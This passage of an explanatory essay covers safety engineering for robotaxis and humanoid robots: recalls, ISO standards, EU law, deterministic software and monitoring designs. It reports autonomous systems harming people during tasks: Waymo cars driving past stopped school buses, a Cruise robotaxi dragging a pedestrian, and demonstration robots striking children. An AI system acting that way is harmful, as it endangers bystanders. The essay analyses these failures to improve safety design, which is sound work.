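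In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district then documented 19 such cases, including one in which a student was still in the road.

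According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo first said that its car in Atlanta had approached a school bus from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. The recall papers, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, give a different cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as in the way and drive on.

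This is much closer to Leveson's account of software accidents than to a random failure of a neural network. Two reasonable requirements conflicted, and the software prioritised the wrong one. A release in August 2025 introduced the faulty behaviour, and Waymo had updated the whole fleet by 17 November. It then filed a software recall for more than 3,000 vehicles. Its safety chief told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect.

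In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The rate of incidents may still have fallen, since the period after the update was longer and the fleet was driving more miles. Waymo also points out that it has received no citations since March 2026, although that period includes the summer holidays. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is investigating too, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

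NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. In May, Waymo paused its motorway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

### What an average can hide

None of the school-bus incidents covered by the recall injured anyone, so they did not worsen Waymo's injury record. If one more crash had seriously injured a child, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen only from 95% to 93%. An excellent average can therefore hide a systematic fault that is rare or happens not to have injured anyone yet.

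The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the fault was harmless. Even if none of the 25 violations that schools in Austin and Atlanta documented injured anyone, the risk of injury could still be as high as about 11% per violation. To judge Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers, we would need to compare the share of stopped school buses that each passes illegally. Violations per mile are the wrong measure because most miles involve no school bus.

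Every car running a faulty version of shared software may also make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas one driver's carelessness doesn't affect how other people drive. A working update corrects all the cars at once. It is therefore especially important to investigate each near miss quickly instead of waiting for the injury rate to change.

A formal rule could help here, but RSS as described would not be enough. A car can pass a stationary bus slowly, at a safe distance, without colliding with anything. The missing rule is easy to write in temporal logic:

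□(S ⇒ ¬P)

where S means that a school bus ahead is showing its stop signals and P that the car is passing it. A monitor could have blocked the decision to drive on whenever the car had recognised the signals. It would not have helped if they were out of view, as Waymo said of the Atlanta case.

Such a monitor also needs input that identifies objects such as buses. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering and braking, may not produce this input, so a separate perception system would have to. Mobileye's 2017 design separates sensing, planning and control. A learned function ranks manoeuvres such as overtaking the car on the left, and RSS limits them. According to Waymo's recall papers, the functions for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses. This suggests some separation between avoiding collisions and deciding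 when to go, but it doesn't establish that independent programs handle the two tasks.

### Robots that have to touch things

A maker of household robots could adopt the safety case almost unchanged, along with Waymo's practice of publishing incidents with the distance driven. It could also agree on assumptions in public. RSS needs input from regulators on how hard a car should assume others will brake, and a similar discussion could settle how fast a robot should assume a person will reach across its path.

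The RSS distance formula is of little use to an arm that has to make contact to do its job. RSS also relies on other road users to behave reasonably, and no comparable rules govern how a toddler behaves in a kitchen. If a child grabs a robot's gripper, it makes no sense to call the robot safe because the child was to blame.

Waymo's statistics would also be hard to reproduce for household robots. Police forces have recorded car crashes for decades, so Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, but nobody keeps comparable records of injuries per hour for chores such as unloading a dishwasher. Hours of operation are also a poorer measure of exposure to risk than miles on city streets. A thousand robots that each worked eight hours a day would collect 3 million hours in just over a year. If no serious injuries occurred, that would be enough to show that they happen less than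 once in a million hours. But if the robots spent nearly all that time folding laundry, the result would provide very little evidence about how safely they carry a pan of boiling water.

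## Humanoid robots at work: standards, law and the emergency stop

Makers of humanoid robots have no safety record like Waymo's, so they rely heavily on standards, most of which were written for other machines. Those standards usually treat a robot as safe once its power is off. This works for a fixed industrial arm, because brakes lock its joints when the power is cut. But a robot that balances on two legs needs powered motors to stay upright, so an ordinary emergency stop makes it fall over.

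Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole. If it starts 5° from the vertical, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at about

√(3 × 9.8 m/s² × 1.7 m) ≈ 7 m/s

or 25 km/h. A real robot with limp joints would probably crumple instead, which is less violent but harder to predict. Brakes on the joints wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride still topples.

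### Stopping without falling

Engineers distinguish several kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, and then cuts it.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes why the company needed the second kind for Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories. At first, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over whenever the two lost contact. Agility later put a dedicated industrial computer inside the robot as a safety controller. It can intervene when the main software makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, keeps the motors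 powered until the robot can stop gently without falling.

A controlled stop, however, needs a working balance controller. If a knee motor breaks or the balancing software fails, the robot may fall whichever button someone presses. Even when the robot is working properly, the right kind of stop depends on the accident. If Digit's elbow has trapped a worker's hand, cutting the power might free the hand but also make the robot fall on the worker.

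A robot with a wide, wheeled base avoids most of this because it stays upright when switched off, but it can't climb stairs or step over a hose. That limitation seems minor for many factory jobs, and makers who choose legs should have to explain why the job needs them.

### How often a protective function may fail

Functional safety is the discipline that sets how reliably a protective function, such as an emergency stop, must work. The function is a chain made up of a sensor or button, the logic that triggers a stop, and the switches that carry it out. ISO 13849-1, a standard that machine builders commonly use, grades the whole chain by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected.

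| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | one in 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | one in about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in a million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 10 million hours |

Designers choose the performance level based on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller provides functions at level d.

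A million hours is 114 years, so engineers don't demonstrate level d by waiting for failures. For hardware, they calculate the failure rate from data on the parts. A relay that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average has a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is level c. Two relays in series, with a circuit that checks both, can reach level d or e. Ordinary software doesn't wear out, so the standards instead specify a development process with written requirements, reviewed code, and tests of each part against its requirement.

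Neither method works well for a neural network that detects people in camera images. Its mistakes don't come from worn parts, nobody can completely specify what a person looks like, and a reviewer can't read the weights as code. The chip that runs the network has a calculable failure rate, but that rate leaves out cases where the chip works and the network still fails to detect a person.

One could test the network instead. Suppose workers walk up to the robot ten times an hour, and failing to detect one of them is a dangerous failure. To stay below one failure in a million hours, the network must miss fewer than one approach in 10 million. Showing this takes 30 million approaches without a miss, by the 3/n rule of thumb.

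A camera that takes 20 pictures a second records 30 million in about 17 days, but these are not independent tests. A detector that misses a man crouching in dark overalls in one picture will probably miss him in the next forty as well. The result also depends on who walks past, so pictures from a warehouse where everyone wears a yellow vest provide little evidence about whether the detector would notice a visitor in a grey coat.

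### Keeping a distance

Once a robot can detect people, it needs a rule for when to stop. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, gives one called speed and separation monitoring. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, took in most of its requirements. With constant speeds, the smallest permitted gap is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + D_s + C

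Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and D_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C is an allowance for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensors detect it.

Take a person who walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and stops in 0.3 s and 0.15 m. With 0.2 m of allowances, the rule requires

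1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m

The gap is calculated like the robotaxi's following distance, except that the person is not assumed to stop. More than half of the gap comes from her walking, so slow software widens it considerably. If the detection network took 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s, the gap would grow to 2.13 m.

The gap is larger still for a humanoid. If a walking robot needed 1.5 s and 0.5 m to stop without losing its balance (invented but plausible figures), the gap would be 3.36 m, which is more room than most factory aisles have. The formula also assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, but one that stops and then topples can reach about another 1.7 m.

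Agility's Melonee Wise told Tech Briefs that safety methods for wheeled warehouse robots don't simply transfer to humanoids, because a humanoid has to balance. She also said the wheeled robots stay safe mainly by never touching anything, which a humanoid that lifts boxes can't do.

### When the robot may touch someone

The alternative is to permit contact but limit how much it hurts. ISO/TS 15066 lists maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body, based largely on the levels at which adults begin to feel pain. When a robot presses or clamps, the limit is 140 N for the chest, 110 N for the abdomen and 65 N for the face. The force of a brief impact on the chest may be twice the clamping limit, but the specification allows no such increase for the face or skull.

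To turn a force limit into a speed limit, treat the body as a spring. The energy of the impact, μv²/2, compresses the spring until the force reaches F, which stores F²/(2k), so

v_max = F_max / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

where k is the stiffness of that part of the body. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, and the impact limit is 280 N. If only an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg strikes the chest, the highest permitted speed is about 0.84 m/s. If a 70 kg humanoid walks into someone with its whole weight behind it, the limit drops to about 0.35 m/s, a very slow shuffle. A head that lands at 7 m/s is far outside anything these limits were meant to allow.

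They also describe healthy working adults. The scope of the first part of the revised ISO 10218 excludes hazards to the public and hazards that arise when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025), so both exclusions apply to a humanoid in a shopping centre.

### A standard for robots that can fall

The proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, lists gaps in three existing standards. ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, on service robots, does not cover industrial sites. The new standard is meant to close the gap for factories and warehouses.

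The standard covers mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. The committee chose this property to define the standard's scope because it causes the new hazard, and did not use the word "humanoid". Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US Association for Advancing Automation (A3), told ZDNet Korea that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, since designs differ in their legs, arms and wheels.

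Franklin said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish around May 2028, 36 months after the project was approved, which she called fast for a standard. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft under review. That is still fairly early, because a wider round of comments and a vote come afterwards, as Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) explains. Novanta, a supplier that helps write the draft, adds that the group wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to reach them. This allows new control methods, but each manufacturer and its assessor must then work out how to show that a learned controller achieves the outcome, which is the hardest question.

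The scope is limited to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes homes, hospitals, robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. A separate second part, on fitting humanoids into particular jobs, is planned.

Franklin argues that customers and regulators turn voluntary standards into requirements by asking for certificates. This is probably right for large factories but much less convincing for a shop that rents a dancing robot for an afternoon.

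### A neural network as the protective device

A robot that works near people without a fence has to detect them, and increasingly it does so with a neural network in the safety chain. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a planned series of documents on this use of AI. The chip maker Nvidia is helping to write it. Riccardo Mariani, a vice president at Nvidia, told ZDNet Korea that the series covers risk analysis, ways AI can fail, testing, and monitoring in use. How strict the requirements are depends on how complex the model is and what it is used for. In June 2026, Nvidia still described the series as an emerging standard.

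Mariani said that the task is to measure and manage uncertainty rather than to reduce errors. He recommended a design like the F-16's, with independent channels, a monitor that detects when the robot has left the conditions it was designed for, and a fallback. A second channel also makes testing more feasible. If a camera network misses one approach in 1,000 and a separate sensor misses one in 10,000, together they miss one in 10 million. Testing that combined rate directly would take roughly 30 million approaches without a miss, but testing the two separately takes roughly 3,000 and 30,000. As with Mobileye's two sensing systems, this works only if the failures are independent, and they aren't when a worker behind a pallet is hidden from every sensor on the robot.

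In June 2026, Nvidia announced Halos for Robotics, a set of products for such designs. The details here come from the company's own description (NVIDIA, 2026). The main parts are a computer called IGX Thor, a board that connects the sensors, an operating system, and a laboratory that helps customers prepare for certification by outside bodies. The computer includes a "safety island", a small processor with its own power supply and clock, physically separate from the processors that run the AI. In one configuration, the AI and the safety functions also run in separate virtual machines, so that a crash in one should not disturb the other. Open-source software monitors the site through fixed cameras, which could see the worker behind the pallet, and adjusts the robots' behaviour.

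NVIDIA describes the safety island as "SIL 3 capable". SIL 3 is a level in IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, and for a function in continuous use it allows the same failure rate as performance level e. "Capable" means that a designer may use the processor in a function at that level. The level does not apply to a person-detection network that runs elsewhere on the same computer, and the whole chain fails at least as often as its least reliable part.

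Outside checks were also less complete than the company's technical description suggests. The company states there that assessments by two German certification bodies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, confirm compliance for both cars and robots. According to the launch press release, however, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robot computer and its software for readiness, and the operating system was available only in early access.

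Agility is the first company to use parts of Halos. It plans to run its person detection on IGX Thor in the fifth-generation Digit, which is supposed to work in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers. Agility calls this "cooperative safety". It has not published how often the detector misses someone, the number a buyer would most want, although it says that safety measures for AI should be quantified and that deployed models need monitoring for new kinds of failure.

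For now, every Digit that Agility has deployed works behind physical barriers whenever its motion or balance could endanger staff. Even the most advanced commercial safety design in this section therefore still depends on barriers. They are a sensible precaution, and they reflect the state of the technology better than the launch announcements do.

### What EU law asks

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a manufacturer of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must involve an independent assessor, known as a notified body, rather than simply declare that the components meet the rules. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in, but only for that system.

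The Regulation also forbids the control system of a self-evolving machine from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The control system must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, the data must be kept for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. A network that keeps learning after sale plainly qualifies, but the wording can be read either way for one whose weights the manufacturer froze before sale, because it was produced by machine learning but no longer evolves. It is also unclear which networks count as safety components. The person detector in a Digit working without a fence surely would, but a VLA that only chooses motions while separate equipment protects people might not. The text is therefore hard to read as a general ban on end-to-end networks.

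Companies usually show that they meet EU product law by following a European standard that the EU has recognised. The German standards body DIN also lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard, but the Regulation applies from January 2027 and the standard is due about sixteen months later. In between, makers of balancing robots have to show that they comply by using the Regulation's general requirements and their own risk assessment.

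The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which in the version passed in 2024 include AI used as a safety component in a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU product laws. Developers must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs and technical documentation, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. People must also be able to oversee the system, and the Act mentions a "stop" button that brings it to a halt in a safe state, though finding that safe state is still an unsolved problem for two-legged robots.

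The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear how directly these duties will apply to robots. During the negotiations, the EU institutions also discussed moving machinery out of the Act's direct scope and putting comparable requirements into the Machinery Regulation, so robot makers may have to meet similar duties under that regulation instead.

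### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Until such rules apply, a humanoid's safety depends heavily on its maker's internal decisions. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

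Gruendel alleges that the robots are strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes a further allegation that impact tests of the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the threshold of pain. If that were accurate, the robot would far exceed the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, though those limits would matter only if it worked within reach of people.

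He also claims that the company, in the same month that it closed a large funding round, "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false, as Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* No ruling on the claims has been reported. If the case makes the test results public, they would be among the few public measurements of how hard a humanoid can hit.

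### Injuries in 2026

Most of the documented injuries in 2026 happened at shows. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that collects news reports. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated, so their details may be wrong.

A humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot that hit a child in the face with its arm in a shopping centre and kept dancing. News reports collected by the AI Incident Database describe a boy in Xinjiang who was kicked in the abdomen, apparently by a Unitree G1 doing a roundhouse kick. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) covers the most serious case,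 in which a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts demonstration at a science museum in Hubei. She lost four teeth, and her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator.

A robot can also send someone to hospital without touching them. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* reports that in March, a woman in Macau was looking at her phone when she noticed a humanoid behind her, and the fright left her needing treatment. A distance rule might not have helped, since the robot didn't have to be close to alarm her.

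We can't calculate an injury rate from these cases, because nobody has counted the shows that went well. They are also weak evidence about learned policies. CBS News notes that most of the impressive displays by humanoids are pre-programmed or remotely operated, and a robot that repeats a kick on schedule is much more like the old taught arm than a VLA. The kicks may have gone exactly as programmed while a child was standing in the way.

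The old remedy of keeping people out of the machine's reach, plus the distance it could fall, would work here too. A rope and an attendant would probably have prevented the injury to the girl's teeth. But ISO 25785-1 won't require either at a museum, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public.

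## Deterministic and physics-based designs: the case for and against

Exact repetition doesn't make a robot safe, since the humanoids that kicked children at shows may well have been repeating fixed programs. Some engineers still think that trained controllers are the wrong basis for robots that work near people. They want designs that follow known equations, or at least software that always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Giuseppe Marino makes the boldest version of this claim, and Edward Lee of the University of California, Berkeley, a more careful one.

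### Artificial integrated cognition

*Why AIC is the only path to certifiable robotics* (Marino, 2026) argues against end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data into motion in a single function. Marino argues that nobody can isolate the part of such a network that failed, prove the limits within which it stays stable, or reconstruct why it acted. He says that regulators will require all three, and that robots controlled this way will therefore never be certified for high-risk uses.

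His alternative, artificial integrated cognition (AIC), combines separate modules governed by physical equations with an internal observer that checks whether each action is coherent, stable and explainable before the robot carries it out.

Marino's description of end-to-end networks is largely right for today's VLAs, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Auto GCAS protects an F-16 from the mistakes of a human pilot, whose brain is at least as opaque as a neural network. An assessor can examine the parts that limit a controller without understanding the controller. Small trained networks can also be verified directly, as the docking spacecraft showed. The proof needed equations for the spacecraft's motion, but the controller was an ordinary neural network.

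Physical equations also leave out much of the information a household robot needs. Engineers can use them to calculate how far an arm travels while it brakes, but not to determine whether a shape on the floor is a coat or a child. A physics-based robot would still need a trained network to tell the difference, and Marino doesn't explain how AIC would do this without one.

The article reports no tests of AIC, and none seem to have been published elsewhere. Marino is the founder and chief executive of QBI-CORE AIC, a company that would benefit if regulators agreed with him.

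He also claims that the EU AI Act is forcing the industry to abandon opaque end-to-end networks. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks, keeping logs and allowing human oversight, don't prescribe any particular design. One duty is to control the quality of training data, which would make little sense if the Act ruled out trained systems. The Act could still favour robots with separate modules in practice, because useful logs may be easier to produce with such designs, but that is a much weaker claim than Marino's.

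### What determinism is good for

Lee's case is about software in general. He isn't neutral either, because he led the development of a programming tool for deterministic systems. But he states his assumptions, and others have been able to test his methods for years.

*Determinism* (Lee, 2021) argues that the word "deterministic" describes models rather than physical machines. Whether a model is deterministic depends on what we count as its inputs and its behaviour. For example, a robot's policy might pick actions at random, using numbers that its computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If we count the seed as an input, the policy is deterministic, because the same image and seed always give the same action. If we leave the seed out, the policy is not deterministic, even though the robot is the same.

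Basing a design on physics doesn't guarantee determinism, since Lee shows that even Newton's laws allow nondeterminism. Suppose three perfectly hard balls on a line collide at the same instant. Conservation of momentum and energy gives two equations, but there are three unknown speeds, so many outcomes satisfy both. Robots often face similar situations, such as when an arm pushing a mug to the back of a full shelf touches several things at once.

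The main practical benefit of deterministic software is that engineers can repeat their tests. Suppose a program depends on the exact timing of its messages and does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, even with identical inputs. The chance that 1,000 test runs all miss the fault is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the program is deterministic, a single run shows how it will always behave on the inputs tested. Engineers can also replay the recorded inputs from an accident, reproduce the fault, and check that their repair works. But the test doesn't show how the program will behave on other inputs, and a robot in a kitchen will encounter new ones every second.

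### The aircraft door

*More Deterministic Software for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2020) uses the example of a passenger aircraft door. Before take-off, flight attendants arm the door so that opening it inflates an evacuation slide. At the gate, they disarm it before opening it. If a computer controls the door and receives the commands "disarm" and "open" over a network, it must handle "disarm" first, or the slide will inflate.

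When "open" arrives and the door is still armed, the computer could open it at once, but a "disarm" command may still be on its way. It could ask the other components whether opening is safe, but it may not know how many answers to expect, and a broken component will never reply. It could also wait, but then someone has to decide how long.

Formal verification alone doesn't solve the problem. Engineers would like to prove that if one component sends "disarm" before another sends "open", the computer disarms the door before opening it. But when the messages come from two computers with separate clocks, their order has no clear meaning until the software includes a model of time.

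Lingua Franca, the tool whose development Lee led, provides one. Programmers write each component in an ordinary language such as C or Python, and Lingua Franca controls when the components run. Every message carries a timestamp, called its logical time. Each component handles its messages in timestamp order, whatever order they arrive in.

The waiting time now has a definite answer. Let W be the longest time a sender needs to compute and send a message, L the longest network delay, and E the largest disagreement between the clocks. A component can safely handle a message with timestamp r when its own clock reaches

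r + W + L + E

Suppose these limits are 2, 10 and 1 milliseconds. One component stamps "disarm" at 100 ms and another stamps "open" at 101 ms, but "open" arrives first, at 104 ms, and "disarm" only at 111 ms. The door computer holds "open" until

101 + 2 + 10 + 1 = 114 ms

By then "disarm" has arrived, and the computer handles it first. The outcome is the same in every run, as long as all delays stay within their limits.

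The outcome can still be wrong. If a faulty component gives "open" a timestamp of 99 ms, the computer will open an armed door every time. The advantage is that the first test with those timestamps will reveal the mistake.

The limits can also fail. If "disarm" arrives at 120 ms, the slide has already inflated. Lingua Franca detects the late message and runs a fault handler, but the handler can't undo the inflation. Paladino, Li and Lee (2026), in *Maxwait*, therefore consider it wisest for the door to wait, with no time limit, until every sender has sent its message or confirmed that none is coming.

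That is sensible at the gate but would be disastrous in a fire, when passengers need the door to open immediately and the slide to inflate. Paladino and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between consistency (all components agree on what has happened) and availability (they respond in time). Deterministic software lets engineers make that choice explicitly, but they still have to decide which matters more for each function. An emergency stop, for example, shouldn't have to wait for a slow camera. *Exploration of Approaches for Robustness and Safety* (2025) describes a Lingua Franca program for a factory robot with a vision system and an emergency stop. The program sets deadlines for some of its reactions, so it can detect when one starts too late.

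### Four sources of variation

Message timing already causes problems in real robot software. Many robots use ROS 2 to pass messages between their programs, but it doesn't guarantee the order in which a component handles messages from different senders. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on Autoware, the open-source driving system, in which a component could receive a velocity signal that didn't match the car's direction.

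Teper and colleagues built a tool that runs existing ROS 2 programs under Lingua Franca without changes to the programs' own code. In tests on a small artificial example and on a reference system based on Autoware, ROS 2 varied the order of the steps, while the converted programs always used the same order. The delay from input to output also became more consistent. The tool can't convert every program. For instance, if several components send messages on one shared channel, the receiver can't identify which component sent each message, and Teper and colleagues see no way to make that deterministic.

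Random sampling of actions is one of three other sources of variation in a learned robot. Engineers can remove it by fixing the seed or always choosing the most likely action, although a policy trained to sample may then perform worse.

Another is parallel arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
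(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

because 32 bits can't hold the 1 next to such a large number. A graphics processor may split a long sum among many small processors and add the parts in whatever order they finish. The differences are usually tiny, but a tiny difference can tip a close decision between two actions. Engineers can force a fixed order, usually at some cost in speed.

Deterministic designs can't remove sensor noise. Two photographs of the same motionless table differ slightly in their pixels, and Lingua Franca guarantees the same behaviour only for the same inputs. People add further variation. Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) used Lingua Franca for an AI system that coaches a human driver. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, they describe the combined effect of the driver, the AI and the changing surroundings as "uncontrollable nondeterminism".

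### Deterministic but unpredictable

A robot may be impossible to predict even if engineers remove all the variation inside its software by fixing the network's weights, turning off sampling, and running every sum in a fixed order.

Imagine a mobile robot that chooses a new direction once a second. In two runs, it starts in almost the same place, with a difference of one millionth of a metre, but each step doubles the difference. After n steps, the two runs are

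0.000001 × 2ⁿ metres

apart. That is about a millimetre after 10 steps and 1.05 m after 20. To predict within a metre where the robot will be in 20 seconds, someone would have to know its position now to about a micrometre, which no ordinary sensor can measure.

Now take a second robot that adds a random error of up to 1 mm at every step, but whose steering halves any deviation it already has. Its deviation can never reach

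1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 mm

The second robot is random, and a person standing beside it can rely on its path. The first is deterministic, and she can't.

The important difference between designs is whether the closed loop shrinks or magnifies errors. Engineers can sometimes prove that it shrinks them, for example with a Lyapunov function that decreases enough at each step to allow for disturbances. Determinism makes such a proof simpler but doesn't replace it. For a vision-language-action (VLA) model, for which nobody has such a proof, fixing the random seed mainly helps testers.

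### Certainty or intelligence

Lee has since come to doubt that deterministic methods can deal with AI at all. In *Certainty or Intelligence* (Lee, 2024), he argues that we want two incompatible things from autonomous machines: proof that they can only behave safely, and the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

His first argument uses Bayes' law, which describes how an observation O should change the probability of a statement S:

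p(S | O) = p(O | S) × p(S) / p(O)

An observation can't change p(S) if it is already 0 or 1, so a system that is certain about S can't learn that it was wrong.

In October 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another collision had thrown into its path. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Suppose a car's software assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to someone being under the car, then detects drag on the wheels that is 1,000 times as likely if someone is there as if no one is. The probability rises to about 9%, which is reason enough not to move. If the software had started from zero, perhaps because an engineer had supposedly proved that nobody could fit under the car, no amount of drag would have changed its estimate.

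Lee regards this point as rather trivial, according to ISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* (2024), the programme of a conference where he presented it. He also argues that formal methods give confidence only in a model of a system, and that they show no sign of scaling to large networks. He further suggests that logic and mathematics may be products of intelligence rather than its foundations, though little in the design of a robot depends on this.

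The argument from Bayes' law is weaker than it looks, because most safety proofs are conditional. The proof for a braking robot establishes something like this:

if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², the robot does not hit the pallet

Engineers can be certain that a safety guarantee follows from its assumptions and still discover that an assumption is false. A monitor like the one for the ground vehicle detects this when the robot slows down more gently than assumed. Certainty about a few limits also leaves a policy free to learn everything else. For example, the simulated car that learned to follow another car kept learning while a verified monitor restricted its actions.

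The scaling argument is stronger. At the same conference, Thomas Henzinger, who co-wrote the work on repairing the delivery drone's certificate, argued for training neural controllers together with neural certificates of their correctness. This approach succeeded on the spacecraft, but that controller had only four inputs and two layers of 20 units. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out the goal of AI systems that provably meet mathematical requirements. Ten years later, nobody can write most of those requirements for a VLA in a kitchen, let alone prove that it meets them. Lee is probably right about whole robots of this kind for the foreseeable future.

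His own proposals are less drastic than his slogan, "pick one". For example, he suggests treating the AI as a sensor, because engineers have long experience with noisy sensors. This works less well than it sounds, because the noise in an ordinary distance sensor mostly averages out over many readings, while a person detector tends to repeat the same mistake in image after image.

His other proposal is envelope protection, which limits the actions an AI can take, as some aircraft limit what their pilots can do. The limits would be certain, and the AI could use its intelligence within them. In the abstract of a later talk, published by the Dutch research platform IPN (2025), he asks how to get the advantages of intelligence "with acceptable risk", which is a more useful question than whether to choose certainty or intelligence.

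### Safety inside the network or around it

Opponents argue that safety should be built into the network. A network trained end to end can use everything in the camera image, while separate modules pass on only the information their designers thought to include. If a vision module outputs only "cardboard box, 30 cm wide", the planner can't account for the box's sagging bottom.

Kim and colleagues accept that training can make behaviour safer, but they object that it provides no separate mechanism to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. Even a well-trained policy can make such a decision in a situation unlike its training data. They add that real robot data contain hardly any catastrophes, so the policy has the fewest examples of the failures that matter most.

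The sponge and drawer experiments support both sides. Better demonstrations made collisions rarer and the filter less disruptive, but only the filter prevented every collision. The only reason to choose between better demonstrations and a filter is that each takes money and time.

Kim and colleagues propose two gates around the policy. The decision gate examines a plan before the robot starts, and can reject it or prompt the user for clarification. The action gate checks every motor command and can change it. Both must be non-bypassable, meaning no plan or command reaches the motors without passing through them. They must also be independent of the policy, with no shared weights or training objectives, so that an auditor can check and update them separately.

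The main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A simple decision gate might apply the rule "no hot objects near children" and reject the plan. The robot would then freeze next to the child with the hot pan still in its gripper.

In their design, the gates work together instead. The monitor draws a zone around the child that moves with her, and makes it larger because the pan is hot. The robot might have to stay 1.0 m away, even though 0.3 m would be enough to avoid a collision. The decision gate lets the plan continue as long as the action gate can keep that distance. The robot slows down, takes a different route and puts the pan down farther away.

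This is a good answer to the problem of the unsafe stop, but it is only a thought experiment. A child running at 1.5 m/s would cover the extra 0.7 m in only about half a second. If the robot is in a corner, there may be no route that keeps the distance. The decision gate would then reject the plan or ask a person for help, and half a second is too short for either.

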